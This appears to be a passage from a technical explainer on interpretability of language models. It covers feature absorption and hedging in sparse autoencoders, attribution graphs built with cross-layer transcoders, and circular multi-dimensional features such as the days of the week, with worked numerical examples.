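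Ideally, each latent would match one feature of the network, so that ablating it would be like deleting a column from a logistic regression. Correlation between features can prevent this. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes the case where one feature occurs only together with another, as with the token "short", which always starts with S. An SAE could represent this token with two active latents, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". It can also get the same reconstruction with only one active latent, by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leaving the other off.

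Suppose the two features have directions of length 1 at right angles, and the penalty is the sum of the latents. Two separate latents, each equal to 1, give a penalty of 2. A single latent whose length-1 direction lies midway between the two feature directions must equal √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favors the merged latent on that token, although merging makes the "starts with S" latent harder to interpret.

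Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features and four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they were independent. When one feature occurred only with another, the latent for the more general feature switched off whenever the more specific feature was active. They then examined SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. In one of them, latent 6510 appeared to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", where latent 1085 was active instead.

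Latent 1085 aligned with a probe for "starts with S" only about a fifth as well as the main latent, 6510, did. But it was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 normally is on its tokens, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating latent 1085 made the model much less likely to name the correct first letter. Ablating it after removing the probe's direction from it had no significant effect.

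A score based on ablating latent 6510 would therefore be zero for this token, even though the model uses the information the latent appears to represent. An L1 penalty has a similar effect on near-duplicate predictors in a logistic regression, but it drops one of them for every borrower, whereas absorption turns a latent off only on particular inputs.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at a time. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the main latent is inactive and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest.

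### Hedging and the proxy effect

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has too few latents, a latent for one feature also picks up part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. This effect, which they call hedging, results from minimising squared error, as the proxy effect does in linear regression.

Suppose a network stores debt and card use along directions u and v at right angles, and an SAE has a latent for debt but none for card use. If the latent's activation equals debt, the decoder direction with the smallest error is u + 0.8v, because 0.8 is the slope of card use on debt. If later layers give u a weight of 1 and v a weight of 0.5, the latent changes the logit by 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 per unit. Debt would have the same coefficient under the linear rule after the lender dropped card use. Here, however, the network still uses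 both features, and it is the SAE that omits card use and whose fitted decoder compensates for the omission.

Unlike the proxy effect, hedging also changes what activates the latent. In one experiment, the first feature was active 25% of the time, and the second was active in 20% of those cases and never otherwise, so the slope of the second feature on the first is 0.2. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single latent on these data. The latent contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first, in both the encoder and the decoder. The first principal component of the data gives the same ratio, 0.25. This ratio is higher than 0.2 because a latent that also responds to the second feature reconstructs both features a little better.

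When the features were independent, the latent tracked only the first feature. When they were negatively correlated, it also picked up a negative amount of the second, as a regression coefficient would. A strong sparsity penalty prevented this mixing, called hedging, for some positively correlated features, but not for negatively correlated features or for a feature that occurs only with another.

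To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. Any old latents that had contained parts of the features the new latents represent should then lose those parts. The researchers compared the result with an SAE that had the same extra training but no new latents. They measured how far the old decoder directions had shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift expected along random directions.

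The shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it was still above zero at the largest width tested, 65,536. The result for the widest SAEs is less convincing because new latents tend to point in directions where activations vary a lot, and ordinary differences between two training runs may also be larger there than in random directions. In one example, the researchers added a latent that detected style sheets in web pages, and the existing latent that changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets.

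Changing the width of the SAE does not solve both problems.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The limit on active latents | Squared reconstruction error |
| Latents for the two features | Both exist | One is missing |
| Relation between the features | One occurs only with the other | Any correlation |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Gets worse | Gets better |

The matryoshka SAE is a proposed remedy for absorption. It requires the first few latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. This discourages gaps in the general latents, because the smallest group has no specific latents to fill them. But the smallest group is effectively a very narrow SAE, so hedging gets worse.

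Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the inner groups less weight in training. Absorption subtracts some of the specific feature from the general latent's encoder and hedging adds some, so the two can cancel. In an artificial example with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave an almost perfect result. On Gemma-2-2B, they used five nested groups, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and gave each group about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one. These weights did better than equal weights or an ordinary SAE on several tests, including how well single latents detect known concepts. But a higher ratio worked better on a test of removing unwanted concepts, and they could not explain why. They show that no single weight can always cancel both effects, and suggest learning a separate one for each latent.

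### Attribution graphs

Even if SAEs found the right features, a researcher would still need to know how those features affect one another and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a method that makes many of these effects linear for a given prompt. The method replaces the network's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts what the MLPs in the same and later layers will add to the residual stream, rather than reconstructing the activations it reads.

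For each prompt, they hold the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their original values. They also add back whatever the transcoder failed to predict, as fixed error terms, so the final output matches the original exactly. The input to any learned feature, before it passes through an activation function with a threshold, is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and error terms:

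contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

An attribution graph draws each contribution as an arrow. For one prompt, the weights can be read much like coefficients, and the contributions correspond to β₁x₁ and β₂x₂ in the loan logit. The baseline is zero, as with input times gradient. Zero makes more sense as a baseline for learned features than for debt because most learned features are inactive on any given text.

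The weights hold only for one prompt, because a different prompt would produce different attention patterns. Even on the same prompt, ablating a feature can change the attention that the graph holds fixed. Suppose a head attends equally to two positions, with a feature of value 2 at the first and a feature of value 1 at the second, so it outputs 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. In the graph, the first feature contributes 1 to this output. But if removing that feature makes the head attend only to the second position, the head outputs 1, a drop of only 0.5. A researcher might record the gap between the predicted and actual drops as self-repair.

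The method also can't explain why an attention head attends where it does. In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traced the three letters back to the words Digital, Analytics and Group, but showed almost no influence from National. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that National mainly affects the attention patterns.

Error terms are another gap, because the graph has no arrows leading into them. They look like regression residuals, but they are part of the network's own computation, not noise. In one example graph, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the input tokens, and the rest started at error terms. Without the fixed error terms and frozen values, the best transcoder for an 18-layer model reproduced the model's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the model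 itself answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by ablating features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another, summed over all paths in the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of the ablation. This is good evidence that the graphs identify the more important connections, but it does not validate the size of each weight. When they made the same change in the original and linearised models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the errors grew in later layers. The influence measure also ignores the signs of the arrows, so it cannot show that two paths cancel.

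Holding parts of the network fixed does not remove correlation between the learned features. If two features usually occur together, each still gets credit in the graph according to its own weight, as debt and card use do under the marginal Shapley value. Transcoders are trained to balance prediction error against sparsity, so absorption and hedging may affect them too, although Chanin and colleagues tested only SAEs.

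### Features with more than one dimension

Every feature so far has had a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found exceptions by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and looking at the activations each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each form a circle in their usual order. The paper calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into two parts that are independent of each other or never active together.

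To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the model's representation of the day to another point on the circle and set the rest of the activation at that token position to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. It usually worked better than replacing the five directions in which the activations vary most. That comparison somewhat favors the circle, because replacing the five directions left information about the original day in the rest of the activation, while the circle intervention removed it.

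GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as expected from guessing. The circle alone is therefore not evidence that a model can calculate with it.

Ablating a single direction gives strange results when a feature's values lie on a circle. In this example, the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, and we project out Monday's direction. The table shows how much of each day's component along its own direction remains, and which day the altered point matches best.

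| Day | Cosine with Monday | Reading that remains | Best match after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0% | None |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 61% | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 95% | Wednesday |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 19% | Wednesday |
| Friday | −0.90 | 19% | Saturday |
| Saturday | −0.22 | 95% | Saturday |
| Sunday | 0.62 | 61% | Saturday |

The loss for Tuesday follows the same rule as the loss for b in the first example, with a cosine of 0.62 instead of 0.6. Thursday and Friday lose far more than Monday's neighbours because they lie almost opposite Monday. An attempt to erase Monday alone would therefore leave only Wednesday and Saturday largely intact. Every direction in the plane accounts for exactly half of the days' variance, so a score based on variance gives every direction the same importance.

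The appropriate test is to ablate the whole plane. Prieto and colleagues did this in a small network that learned to add numbers on a cycle, as on a clock face. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94% when they kept only the dimensions that encode positions on circles, and to 3% when they removed only those dimensions. In a second network, which judged the relative positions of American cities, accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the dimensions that encode a city's coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those. This test requires knowing in advance which dimensions belong together.

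A circle can arise in two ways. In the word experiment, the months form one because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. In the clock-face network, no pair of numbers occurs more often than any other, so correlation cannot explain the circles. That network uses positions on a circle to calculate. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together, but they leave separating the two causes in real language models to future work.

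It is also unclear whether positions between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" does, which suggests a continuous scale of time. But a phrase before the day's name could also shift all seven days in the same direction. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests for this by taking passages that end in a weekday and swapping in each of the seven days, so the preceding text stays the same.

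Nobody knows how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few others that they could interpret among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, and could not tell whether few exist or their method missed some. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that curved and multi-dimensional representations limit the view that each feature is a single direction, but does not establish how often either kind occurs.
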